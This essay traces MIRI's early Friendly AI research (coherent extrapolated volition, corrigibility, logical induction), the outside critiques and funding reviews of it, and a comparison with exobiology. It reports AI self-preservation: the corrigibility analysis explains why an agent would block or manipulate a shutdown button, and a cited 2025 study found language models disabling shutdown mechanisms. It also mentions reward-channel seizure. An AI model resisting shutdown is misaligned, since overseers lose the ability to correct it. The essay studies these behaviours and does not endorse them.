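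To count as an answer, the proposal had to define, precisely enough for an AI to carry out, how to turn facts about people's brains into a verdict about what they want. Yudkowsky had no such definition. He called the central step "something complicated", described spread, muddle and distance as ad hoc, and wrote that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He also allowed that some of the remaining problems might be impossible or ill-defined. Even a working program would have been hard to check, because a verdict that surprises everyone could be either a mistake or the moral progress the method is meant to anticipate.

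He thought the hardest part was designing a framework for specifying any stable goal that wouldn't wipe out humanity, not the content itself. He considered it relatively straightforward, in theory, to keep a well-specified goal constant while an AI rewrites itself. MIRI's mathematicians were still working on related problems a decade later.

Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, later presented the proposal as an approach to machine ethics (the study of how to make intelligent machines act well) and as an alternative to programming machines with one particular moral theory.

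### Writing for the public

For most of the next eight years the institute put more effort into explaining the problem than solving it. In 2003 Yudkowsky had told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned to write a book on rationality to attract talent. The institute appointed Tyler Emerson as director in 2004 and moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. That winter the investor Peter Thiel led a drive that matched donations up to $100,000.

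From 2006 to 2012 the institute held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on human reasoning for the websites *Overcoming Bias* and LessWrong. The practical goal had become recruiting people who would take the problem seriously and think well about it, rather than producing a technical result.

### The turn to mathematics

In November 2012 the institute held an eight-day workshop on logic, probability and reflection. The four participants were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who both worked at Google (MIRI, 2013). They were interested in how an AI could reason about its own reasoning, which it would need to do before rewriting itself.

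One obstacle was a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s. A consistent formal system that can express arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. The four found that probabilities allow a system to come very close. They proved that there is a way of assigning a probability P to every sentence φ so that, for all fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

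Such a system is certain about its own probabilities to any finite precision, though never about their exact values. The proof showed that a suitable probability assignment exists but gave no way to compute one.

In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion. The following month it announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013). It also made technical research its main activity. Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, explained this shift in an October 2013 discussion that appears in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. He thought nobody else would do the technical work, and that it attracted stronger thinkers than strategy research and made more headway with academics. Other groups had also taken over much of the institute's earlier work, including rationality training.

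MIRI wrote down open problems, invited mathematicians and programmers to workshops, and hired some of them. Nate Soares was working at Google when he attended a workshop in December 2013, and MIRI offered him a job soon afterwards. In the 2015 introduction to *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*, he wrote that he had produced a dozen papers in the past year, half of them as main author. Six of the papers belonged to the technical agenda that MIRI later called agent foundations.

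MIRI's budget grew from about $950,000 in 2014 to $1.65 million in 2015. In May 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, on machine learning. By that autumn it employed seven technical researchers, not counting contractors.

The agent foundations researchers wanted a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner and decision-maker, leaving efficiency aside. They had a partial model in AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But it needs infinite computing power, and it can't represent itself as part of the world, so it can't consider that someone might alter its program. In 2015 Soares set MIRI the goal of producing a version without this second defect by 2020. He called the goal "very ambitious",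 but other mathematicians could at least recognise if someone achieved it.

### Corrigibility

An AI is *corrigible* if it doesn't resist its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* described why this is hard to achieve, before the word was in use. An AI that tries to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, will try to stop anyone from changing that function, because after the change it would no longer pursue the outcomes that score highly now. Omohundro (2008) similarly argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its makers took special precautions.

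Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong turned this into a mathematical problem in the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. An AI acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI acts again. The obvious approach is to score the AI on its normal work if they don't press the button and on shutting down properly if they do.

If the work is worth 100 points and a proper shutdown is worth 10, the AI gains 90 points by making sure nobody presses the button. If the programmers raise the shutdown score to 150, the AI gains 50 points by pressing the button itself or frightening them into pressing it.

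Armstrong had suggested making the AI indifferent by adding a correction to the shutdown score:

correction = E[work score | button not pressed] − E[shutdown score | button pressed]

E stands for the expected value, given what the AI has done so far. In the first case the correction is 90, and the AI gains nothing by causing or preventing a press. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. It would dismantle the button for a little spare wire, or build a more capable successor without a button.

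"Corrigibility" (2015) sought a design for an AI that would shut down when someone pressed a button, have no incentive to cause or prevent the press, and pass the same behaviour on to anything it built. The paper reported that no proposal met all these conditions. This question was much better defined than the one about human values, because anyone could propose a utility function and anyone else could look for a case in which it failed.

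### Logical uncertainty and logical induction

In ordinary probability theory, a statement that follows from the axioms has probability 1 and one that contradicts them has probability 0, even if working out which is which would take longer than the age of the universe. The axioms already settle whether some extremely distant digit of π is a 7, but a sensible person who can't compute the digit would give it a one in ten probability of being a 7. *Logical uncertainty* is the problem of saying what makes such a judgement reasonable.

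MIRI's researchers cared about it because an AI considering a new version of its own code is in the same position. The code determines what the new version will do, but the AI may be unable to work that out in advance.

Their most substantial result came in September 2016, when Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues released *Logical Induction*. MIRI (2016) reported that two earlier papers, both written that year by Garrabrant with others, had led directly to it. The idea is to treat probabilities as prices in a betting market:

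1. Each day, a slow but reliable process adds to a list of proved statements.
2. The reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each statement it is considering. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false.
3. Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader can be any program that runs reasonably fast, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.
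4. A trader beats the reasoner if its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible winnings grow without limit.

A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can beat it. Suppose it prices a long series of claims at 20 cents each, and each claim is that a particular distant digit of π is a 7. If a tenth of them are true, a trader that sells one share in each collects 20 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average. By keeping its bets small until earlier ones have paid off, the trader can limit its losses and keep profiting forever. A logical inductor therefore can't keep the price at 20 cents. If the digits look random to every fast program, the price has to approach 10 cents.

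Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that logical inductors exist and gave an algorithm for one. Each day, the algorithm simulates more traders, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which the traders together can win almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true. They also derived many properties from the criterion that defines a logical inductor. The price of each statement settles over time, and in the limit the prices obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can list a series of provable statements, the inductor learns to price them near $1 as they come up, even if the proofs take vastly longer to find.

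These guarantees hold only in the long run. The theorem gives no useful limit on how long the reasoner takes to become sensible, and at any given time it may assign an absurd probability to a particular statement. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. The result covers only beliefs, not what goals an AI should have or how it should use its beliefs to choose between actions. Choosing is difficult for a program that can predict its own choice, because it must still work out what would happen if it did something else.

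### What the researchers assumed and what they lacked

Most of this work assumes that the AI has an explicit utility function and can rewrite its own code. Asking whether an AI will protect its utility function requires the first assumption, and asking whether the successors it creates will keep the same goals requires the second. Both assumptions also favour questions that a proof could answer.

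Yudkowsky defended the emphasis on proof in the 2013 discussion. He argued that an AI that rewrites itself might make a fatal error with any single change, and that becoming superintelligent would alter its circumstances so much that earlier tests would be a poor guide. Even if a system had worked in 10,000 simulations, its first use in the real world could not be treated as just one more trial. He doubted that statistical testing could give even 90% confidence in a superintelligent system. Jacob Steinhardt, later an adviser to Open Philanthropy, wasn't convinced that safety had to be built in from the ground up, and objected to relying entirely on formal proof.

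MIRI's staff knew that AI might not be built their way. Muehlhauser said in the same discussion that the fastest route to general AI was probably some "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". They were studying the kind of AI they thought people could make safe, even though they thought another kind was more likely. Yudkowsky was mostly content to put the statistical learning methods of the day inside a Friendly AI, as long as those methods didn't control how the AI modified itself. He was much more worried about the same methods running on a computer the size of the moon.

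Early Friendly AI theorists had no learning system that resembled the AI they feared, so they couldn't test whether one would resist changes to its goals or disable its off switch. They also had no agreed formal definition of success for the field as a whole. The button problem and logical induction had precise criteria, but people could still disagree about whether meeting them would make an AI safer.

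This research also received little outside evaluation. Some papers passed ordinary peer review, including one from 2015 at a conference on interactive theorem proving. But MIRI's work often fitted no academic subfield, and when Open Philanthropy commissioned a review in 2016, it found few people clearly qualified to assess the work.

Few other people seem to have worked on these questions. Yudkowsky claimed in 2004 that only his institute had tried to address the risk that an AI's programmers might choose the wrong moral principles. Open Philanthropy believed that very few others were paying much attention to the alignment problem in 2001, and that MIRI then spent many years working on technical research "while few others were". Both accounts are impressions rather than counts, and Yudkowsky was describing his own field. They also leave out people who studied parts of the problem for other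 reasons. For example, in 2004, the same year as *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the philosopher Haim Gaifman published a paper on how a reasoner with limited resources should assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic.

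## Was early Friendly AI theory overlooked or premature?

By 2011, supporters and critics of Friendly AI theory were arguing about whether it had come too early. Holden Karnofsky joined the argument as a sceptic and later helped decide whether to fund the work, so his writings show how an outsider's view changed with more evidence.

### Objections in 2011 and 2012

In May 2011 Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, whether the Singularity Institute had produced anything likely to make AI friendly. Karnofsky and Tallinn's *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011) is an edited transcript of their call and the emails that followed. Tallinn thought the institute's main contribution was pointing out the problem. He also wanted it to build tools such as "tripwires", mechanisms hidden from an AI that would shut it down if it behaved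 unexpectedly, but he admitted that nobody knew when they would be needed.

Karnofsky said working on Friendly AI theory so early was like trying to "design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He expected people to find new ways of thinking about intelligence before anyone built a superhuman AI, which would probably make the institute's current work irrelevant. Tallinn replied that he put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster in double digits, so he felt like someone with a terminal disease looking for a cure. Even if it was too early to build the tools, doing nothing seemed much worse to him. But this doesn't answer Karnofsky's objection, because a higher chance of disaster makes a solution more valuable but no easier to find.

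Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also took part in the call. He thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would probably not apply to what actually happened. Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might be no bomb, or one quite different from what they imagined, and that the steps they thought would defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky was willing to suppose that there was a bomb, but he thought people who knew nothing about bombs could do little to help the bomb squad by coming up with ideas before it arrived. Karnofsky's objection was that the area was premature, which time could fix, but waiting would not help if, as Amodei suspected, the concepts never fit.

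Karnofsky also wanted a way to test the institute. He argued that if its staff had unique insights into AI, they should be able to produce useful software along the way, for example in speech recognition or translation. Tallinn compared the institute's work to developing a cure for a terminal disease, and saw no reason why such a cure should have to be useful for something else as well.

A year later, Karnofsky (2012) published a long critique of the institute on LessWrong. He asked readers to imagine that it had a formal argument that its AI's goals were friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument. Even then, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail without feedback from experiments. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai that cryptographers, after decades of practice, still publish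 security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to rest on the wrong definition of security.

He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would eventually seem nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. He pointed out that in ordinary software development, people often can't separate intelligence from helpfulness. As far as he could tell, the programmers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, could judge its intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would. Friendliness might therefore come as part of any successful attempt to build an AI.

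Karnofsky's other main complaint was that the institute ignored "tool" AI, which displays recommendations and lets the user decide whether to follow them, as Google Maps does with routes. He thought this would be much safer than an agent that acted on its own recommendations. It could also help people work out and test ideas about friendliness, which might make all the earlier theory unnecessary.

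Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) dealt only with this last complaint. He argued that a tool AI would need much the same parts as an agent, including a model of the world, a way of finding the user in that model, and a way of choosing among more plans than it could ever check. It would also have to explain the plan it chose, and any of these parts could go wrong. He thought finding such faults was a specialist skill that people could practise on equations before anyone built the machine. For example, a specialist who read Marcus Hutter's equations for AIXI could see that the agent would try to seize control of its own reward channel. By Yudkowsky's account, Hutter accepted this after some discussion with the institute's staff.

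If different designs share the same problems, work on those problems can still be useful even if the guess about the design is wrong. This partly answers the Facebook comparison, but Yudkowsky did not address Karnofsky's point about the lack of experiments.

Karnofsky's own expectations about future AI also held up poorly. In the 2011 emails he doubted that a program could learn general intelligence by trial and error, and expected that its makers would first have to understand and formalise what intelligence is. He noted that superhuman chess programs had come from people working out the right algorithm, not from a program that started with only the rules. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself. His mistake tends to support his view that it was too early to theorise about future AI.

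### Karnofsky changes his mind

Karnofsky's critique relied partly on the selection argument. No recognised expert endorsed the institute's views, so he assumed experts had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to state. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explains how he came to think he had misread their silence.

After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of appearing unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. In June 2014 he wrote that he was trying to establish whether people weren't acting because of "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or were failing to act when action might well help. He guessed the latter.

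In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message Karnofsky considered very similar to the institute's. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore the book or attack it. Instead it drew a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Friends in the field told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He saw no AI researcher use the argument about tools that he himself had made. By early 2015 he had concluded that there was no hidden body of counterarguments, because no academic field covered the subject.

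This is good evidence that capable people had overlooked the risk. But researchers can agree that a danger is real without finding a particular mathematical theory about it useful.

### The 2016 review

In 2016, Open Philanthropy set out to judge the theory itself. MIRI sent it five papers or results that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy, all from the previous 18 months. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own. The selection leaned towards work by newer staff because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher might contribute.

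Two of four technical advisers (Amodei, Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) read each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as external reviewers of the papers. The remaining result, on logical induction, was still confidential and had no write-up, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, assessed it.

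The advisers and the outside reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who got a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to reason to some extent about its own proof system. Its outside reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have done this. Open Philanthropy thought the five pieces together were roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

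The comparison is unflattering, but it suggests that the area had some workable questions, since a student without any would have produced nothing. The reviewers' doubts about relevance were more damaging. The advisers generally didn't think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Half of that period has now passed, and the most capable AI systems are built with deep learning.

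Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for it to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. It made a grant at all partly because it thought its assessment might be wrong, and noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, was also the most optimistic. It also believed that how MIRI communicated had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI.

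Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that people would probably be unable to prove strong claims about it. MIRI used logic because it offered the simplest setting for studying a reasoner that can't work out everything its beliefs imply. He traced most of the disagreement to two questions: whether it would be very hard to align a smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and whether basic research could influence which kind of AI people built first. He thought the answer to both was yes, and the advisers seemed less convinced.

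One adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate future rewards. Soares thought such work was worthwhile but expected the existing field to do it anyway. In effect, he was claiming that MIRI's area was overlooked. He wanted MIRI to look for "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", meaning problems that were not especially hard but didn't suit the usual methods of computer science.

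Soares had also predicted the reviews. He gave one of the papers on logical uncertainty a 60% chance of being called "meh" by an outside reviewer, and 20% each for good and bad. He gave the theorem-prover paper, which impressed its outside reviewer most, only a 10% chance of "good". MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, their lukewarm response is weak evidence of how much progress it had made. But outsiders would also have had almost no way to check MIRI's work, which was one of Karnofsky's complaints in 2012.

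### Researchers' lack of interest as evidence

In 2017 Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, considered how strongly the small number of AI researchers who had taken up MIRI's theory counted against it. He was asking about the core of agent foundations, the description of an ideal reasoner and decision-maker. He had already spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

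Dewey thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that such a description would apply to advanced AI. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI, which was very close to what MIRI wanted, didn't seem to have helped in this way either, although two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired them. Soares answered that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, and he offered Bayesian probability as a better example of useful basic theory.

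Researchers' lack of interest lowered Dewey's estimate further, and he arrived at about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming little other alignment research took place. He then halved this to 10% because he thought another approach, training an AI to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval, would probably leave little need for the theory. On these rough figures, the lack of interest reduced his estimate less than either the theory's poor fit with real systems or the existence of an alternative did.

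He knew that AI researchers might have ignored MIRI for social reasons, since it stood outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He gave three grounds for thinking that this didn't explain enough:

- The reviewers had described the papers thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately. He would have expected cruder and more uniformly dismissive reviews from people who were reacting to MIRI's reputation.
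- He knew the technical advisers' views from long discussions, and they cared about alignment themselves.
- Other topics that MIRI had proposed did attract researchers. Staff and students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at UC Berkeley, were publishing on how to specify human values and how to make an AI accept correction.

The last of these is the most convincing, because it holds MIRI's reputation roughly constant. If that reputation had driven researchers away, it should have driven them away from corrigibility too. But corrigibility is easier to connect to the learning systems that most AI researchers already study, so their preference for it may reflect their existing skills rather than which questions mattered most.

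Dewey then gave a counterexample to his own argument. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, mostly because of conversations with the very few philosophers he knew to have examined it seriously. Yet it had far fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would have expected, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't apply this explanation to the theory of ideal reasoning, because he knew of no comparable experts who had examined that work closely and been impressed.

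Later that year, an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety wrote a very positive review of logical induction, and Open Philanthropy gave this as a main reason for a new grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. It had previously found nobody so well qualified who was so enthusiastic. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement, since by then it had funded several other AI safety groups. Its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical on balance, but it was now more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

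One enthusiast is limited evidence, particularly when a funder has spent more than a year talking to experts about the work. But Dewey had counted the absence of people like this against the theory.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million in 2019, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2020)* (2020) records a further $7.7 million. This brought the total since 2016 to about $14.6 million, although the funder's view of the pros and cons had hardly changed. A shortage of money can't explain much of what happened to MIRI's research after 2017. But we can't tell from the grants what a well-funded agent foundations programme would have achieved, because MIRI was free to spend the money on other things and largely did.

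### Three readings of the record

If Friendly AI theory was premature, its founders could not have got much further with more colleagues. The systems they worried about didn't exist, and nobody went on to build the kind of AI they worked on. The advisers' consensus about deep learning fits this reading.

If early Friendly AI theory was overlooked, more people would have been useful, and social barriers kept them away. Researchers were afraid of looking unserious, MIRI alienated some of them, and its questions belonged to no university department. Newcomers would also have struggled to know where to start. In October 2013, Yudkowsky said in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) that he still needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible.

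On a mixed reading, the early theorists identified dangers worth looking for, but their formal theory has so far done little to remove them. Yudkowsky came close to this view in comments that Soares attached to his reply. He thought most of the benefit came from stating problems clearly enough for others to see they were unsolved. Stuart Armstrong's method for making an AI indifferent to its off switch had failed completely, but Yudkowsky still considered it a great advance over joking that the person holding the switch might be in danger.

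These readings imply different things about what should have happened to the early questions once AI systems that people could study arrived:

| Early question | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Will an AI resist attempts to switch it off or change its goals? | Researchers can test this on language models |
| Can an AI talk its gatekeeper into releasing it? | Researchers can test this with a real AI in place of a human actor |
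| Can an AI learn what people want from examples and feedback? | Developers test this whenever they train an assistant |
| What design would make an AI indifferent to its off switch and pass this on to its successors? | Still theoretical |
| How should a reasoner with limited time judge mathematical statements? | Solved in the long run by logical induction; the practical version is still theoretical |
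| How should an agent choose if it can predict its own choice? | Still theoretical |
| What would humanity want if it knew more and thought faster? | Still theoretical, with no definition that an AI could carry out |
| How should the institute structure the self-improving AI it planned to build? | Dropped, along with the plan to build it |

The first question in the table now has a fairly direct test. Yudkowsky in 2004, and Soares and his colleagues in 2015, expected an AI to interfere with its off switch. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave language models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several leading models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and kept working, even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with it. In some versions of the experiment,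 a model did this in up to 97% of runs.

How often the models resisted depended on how clearly the researchers phrased the instruction and where they put it. The 2015 mathematics gives no reason to expect this, since it describes an agent whose utility function fixes the value of shutting down. A language model has no explicit utility function, so nobody could simply add Armstrong's correction to it. The behaviour the theorists worried about appeared in a system that didn't fit their model, and it may partly reflect confusion about conflicting instructions. The experiment therefore supports their choice of question much more than their formal treatment of it.

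More researchers could not have run this experiment in 2005. The questions about how an AI would actually behave were premature, and people could do little more than state and argue about them. Having the questions ready may have helped later researchers know what to test, but it is hard to say how much, because somebody would probably have noticed a language model disabling its off switch without them.

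The theoretical question behind logical induction was overlooked in a narrow sense, because a few additional capable mathematicians might well have answered it years earlier. The proof doesn't depend on any AI system that existed in 2016. Garrabrant and his colleagues reached it within months of two preliminary papers, and Gaifman had published on a closely related problem in 2004. But the answer had no clear use in making AI safe, and nobody could yet test the questions that bore most directly on real AI systems.

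The mixed reading fits this record best, but the theory could still become useful. If AI systems come to design their own successors, for instance, people will need to know whether the successors keep the same goals, which was one of the theorists' original concerns. Karnofsky's 2012 forecast also looks half right. Much of the theory has had little influence on how people build AI, but the idea that an AI's goals might conflict with people's remained relevant, as he had accepted by 2015.

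### MIRI's own verdicts and agent foundations since 2024

MIRI has lost confidence in its technical research in two steps. From 2017 it put its main effort into new research directions that required much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had largely failed, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was not judging agent foundations, which a small team continued to study. In 2021 and 2022 MIRI neither cut that team nor tried to expand it.

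In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Its leaders now thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve the technical problem before somebody built a smarter-than-human AI, and they wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards one. The agent foundations team left in 2024, after MIRI considered changing the team's focus or sponsoring it as an independent group with its own funding. MIRI's leaders still thought it was better for somebody to do the work, but they had too little hope in it to keep supporting it.

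The researchers have not found another home of the same kind. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI staff but raised relatively little. At last report, its organisers were still looking for a better arrangement, and the researchers seemed likely to apply for grants individually. Some supporters regret the lack of an institution to handle money and administration, but not the lack of a common agenda, because they think people in such an uncertain area should follow their own ideas.

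MIRI's loss of hope is better evidence about the theory than the silence of AI researchers in 2012. Its leaders understood the work, had spent years on it and had good reason to want it to succeed, so neither stigma nor poor communication can explain their change of mind. But they were judging whether it could succeed in the time they thought was left, and had become pessimistic about nearly all technical research on alignment, including approaches whose researchers had plenty of AI systems to study. Soares and Yudkowsky now believe that people should not attempt the problem at their present level of ability, and should first look for ways to make humans more intelligent. That suggests they consider the problem too hard for anyone alive today, whether or not the early theorists started on it too soon.

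## What happened to other fields founded before their object existed?

People have founded other fields around things that nobody could examine. Biologists planned a search for life on other planets before any spacecraft had reached one, and physicists worked out what a quantum computer could do before anyone had built a working part of one. The engineer Eric Drexler described molecular factories that chemists still can't make. These fields are older than AI safety, so it is easier to see which of their early questions people could have answered at the time.

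### Exobiology

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg visited the biologist J. B. S. Haldane in Calcutta. *What history tells us X. Fifty years ago* (Morange, 2007) reports that they imagined Soviet leaders might celebrate the fortieth anniversary of the October Revolution by exploding an atomic bomb on the Moon. Lederberg feared that spacecraft would contaminate other worlds before anyone could look for life there, or bring dangerous microbes back. He coined the word *exobiology* for the study of life beyond Earth. In the National Library of Medicine's *Launching a New Science*, he remembers no other biologist who treated space exploration as a serious prospect.

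Exobiologists had no extraterrestrial organism to study and no way to put a laboratory on another planet. They also had only one example of life, because all organisms on Earth share an ancestor. Biologists therefore couldn't tell which shared features are necessary for life and which are accidents of its history on Earth, and Lederberg saw this as a reason to look for life elsewhere.

Preventing contamination required none of these things. Researchers needed to know how microbes from Earth survive on a spacecraft and how to kill them, and they had plenty of those microbes to study. One standard allowed a mission at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of disrupting an alien ecosystem, a figure that *How the Cold War Created Astrobiology* (Nautilus, 2014) calls somewhat arbitrary. The work was useful even if Mars had no life, because a detector could have mistaken microbes carried from Earth for Martian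 ones. It continues today, and *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team* (Cowing, 2026) reports that NASA has set up a new group to shape its rules for Mars.

In September 1960 Lederberg described the next five years of work in *Comment on Long Range Plans NASA Space Flight Programs* (Lederberg, 1960). Astronomers would observe the planets from balloons and satellites, and chemists would analyse meteorites. The most urgent task was to develop instruments to detect microorganisms, in time for the first landings, which he expected around 1965. He planned little beyond that, because each experiment would depend on the results of the last and biologists had no rigorous theory for predicting what they would find.

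Lederberg also said which work should wait. His committee thought nobody knew enough about the Moon's surface to design a significant biological experiment there. A device might one day sift a square metre of lunar soil for spores, to a depth of ten centimetres, but he thought it would be "premature" to work out the details before anyone knew the soil's texture. Unlike most founders of new fields, he could name the missing fact that would make the question workable.

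NASA's first grant in biology, $4,485 in March 1959, went to the microbiologist Wolf Vishniac for a prototype life detector. As NASA (2023) recounts in its history *On Mars*, Vishniac had to detect something that might not exist and whose form nobody knew. He and other exobiologists narrowed the problem in steps:

1. They assumed that life would be based on carbon, because no other element they knew of forms such stable and varied compounds.
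2. They looked for microbes, because a lander could carry only small, light detectors.
3. They decided against relying on reproduction, which happens at intervals that vary enormously between species, or on movement, which an organism might not show during a short experiment.
4. They preferred metabolism, which continues at a low rate even in spores and seeds. It can change acidity or temperature, or release gas.
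5. They planned to use several detectors, because they would not believe a negative result from only one.

Any of these assumptions could have been wrong, but the engineers could at least test their detectors on soil from Earth. Lederberg's device, the "multivator", was the size of a milk bottle and looked for a faint fluorescent glow. The engineers were too optimistic about the schedule. According to Time's *Space Exploration*, the multivator was due on Mars in 1966, but no American lander arrived until 1976.

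In the summer of 1964, a group of scientists met at Stanford to advise NASA on whether to search Mars for life. They thought it entirely reasonable to believe that Mars was inhabited, but they argued that the search would be worthwhile either way. Finding life would show that life on Earth was not unique, and finding none would let them study how an Earth-like planet develops without it. Lederberg, who co-chaired the study, questioned whether anyone but enthusiasts would attend such meetings.

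The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson (1964) had attacked exobiology in *Science* a few months earlier, calling it a curious development because "this 'science' has yet to demonstrate that its subject matter exists". In a passage reproduced on daviddarling.info, he compared the search to gambling at terrible odds and thought it looked more like a wild spree than a sober scientific programme. Morange writes that Simpson was hostile because he feared molecular biology would take money from evolutionary biology, and because he resented NASA for consulting biochemists instead of evolutionary biologists. By Morange's account, Simpson also thought exobiology could not succeed even if extraterrestrial life existed, since studying it would be worthless if it resembled life on Earth, and nobody would recognise it as alive if it was very different.

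Simpson was right that exobiologists had no extraterrestrial organisms to study, and they still have none. But his dilemma is too strong. Organisms that resembled ours but had a separate origin would be very informative, because they would show which features of life tend to recur. His jibe also applies only to the study of extraterrestrial organisms, and exobiologists spent most of the 1960s on questions about microbes, instruments and planets.

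Many life scientists thought a different NASA project was premature, although its object existed. The Biosatellites carried plants, flies and a monkey into orbit to find out how weightlessness and radiation affect them. *Life Sciences*, a chapter of a NASA history, describes a dispute between experimenters who wanted to explore and critics who wanted to wait until laboratory work had made a definitive result almost certain. The monkey died in 1969, and poor preparation and inadequate controls made its death hard to interpret. Exobiologists had an advantage because they had more than a decade to prepare before they could land anything on Mars.

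The Mariner 4 probe photographed a dry, cratered Mars in 1965, and in 1976 NASA landed two Viking spacecraft there. According to Earth Magazine's *Protecting planets from us*, they were the only Mars craft that NASA fully sterilised with heat. One Viking experiment fed the soil a solution containing radioactive carbon, and the soil released radioactive gas, as it would have if it contained living microbes. But another instrument found no organic compounds, and most scientists now attribute the gas to reactive chemicals in the soil. Morange considers Viking's biology experiments an unequivocal technical success, but their results halted similar missions for a while.

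Exobiologists then turned to more questions they could answer on Earth. From the late 1970s, researchers found organisms living around volcanic vents on the ocean floor, and bacteria that survive drying, freezing and radiation. Researchers used these organisms as stand-ins for life in harsh conditions elsewhere. The field became known as astrobiology in the 1990s. In 1995, astronomers found the first planet known to orbit a star like the Sun.

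Even studying a stand-in can require new tools. The astrobiologist Frances Westall needed nearly twenty years to confirm that tiny structures in Australian rocks 3.45 billion years old were fossil microbes. She told National Geographic (*Où la NASA cherche-t-elle des traces de vie extraterrestre ?*) that she had to wait for an instrument that could measure such small traces of carbon. This work will probably be harder with rocks on Mars, which scientists can't hold. The rover Perseverance has found traces of chemical reactions there that either microbes or geological processes could have caused.

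Space Daily's *After nearly 70 years of searching, humanity has found no confirmed evidence* (2026) describes this rock and the disputed chemistry of a planet 124 light-years away as fragments of evidence. Drake reports in *Has NASA already found life on Mars?* that some scientists think their colleagues have been too cautious about the signs from Mars. According to Grossman's *NASA seems to be backing away from hunting for life on Mars* (2026), NASA's changing priorities have left the future of the search uncertain.

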